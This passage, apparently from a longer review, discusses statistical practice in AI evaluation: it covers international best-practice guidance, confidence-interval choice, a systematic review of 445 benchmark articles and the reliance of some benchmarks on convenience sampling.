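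*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives useful advice on the stages before the interpretation of results, which it leaves out of scope. It notes that the number of items affects statistical power, and that more varied items reduce the risk that a shared quirk will affect the results. It also advises evaluators who adjust their prompts or scoring rules along the way to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. An interpretability team could keep a similar record of the layers, strengths and scoring rules it tried.

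Arawjo complains that guidance of this kind often asks for intervals without saying which to use, and that concrete advice elsewhere tends to assume large benchmarks. The Canadian page doesn't say which interval to use, so a team could follow it exactly and still use the Wald interval.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, shows the need for guidance. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, only 16% of these articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo describes the same figure more broadly, as the share that "report any statistics", but an article could give a standard error for each score without using it in a comparison. The reviewed articles date from 2018 to 2024, so the figure may not describe current practice.

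*EvalSafetyGap* adds that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever items were easy to obtain. An interval computed for such a benchmark has the same limitation as one for hand-picked prompts.
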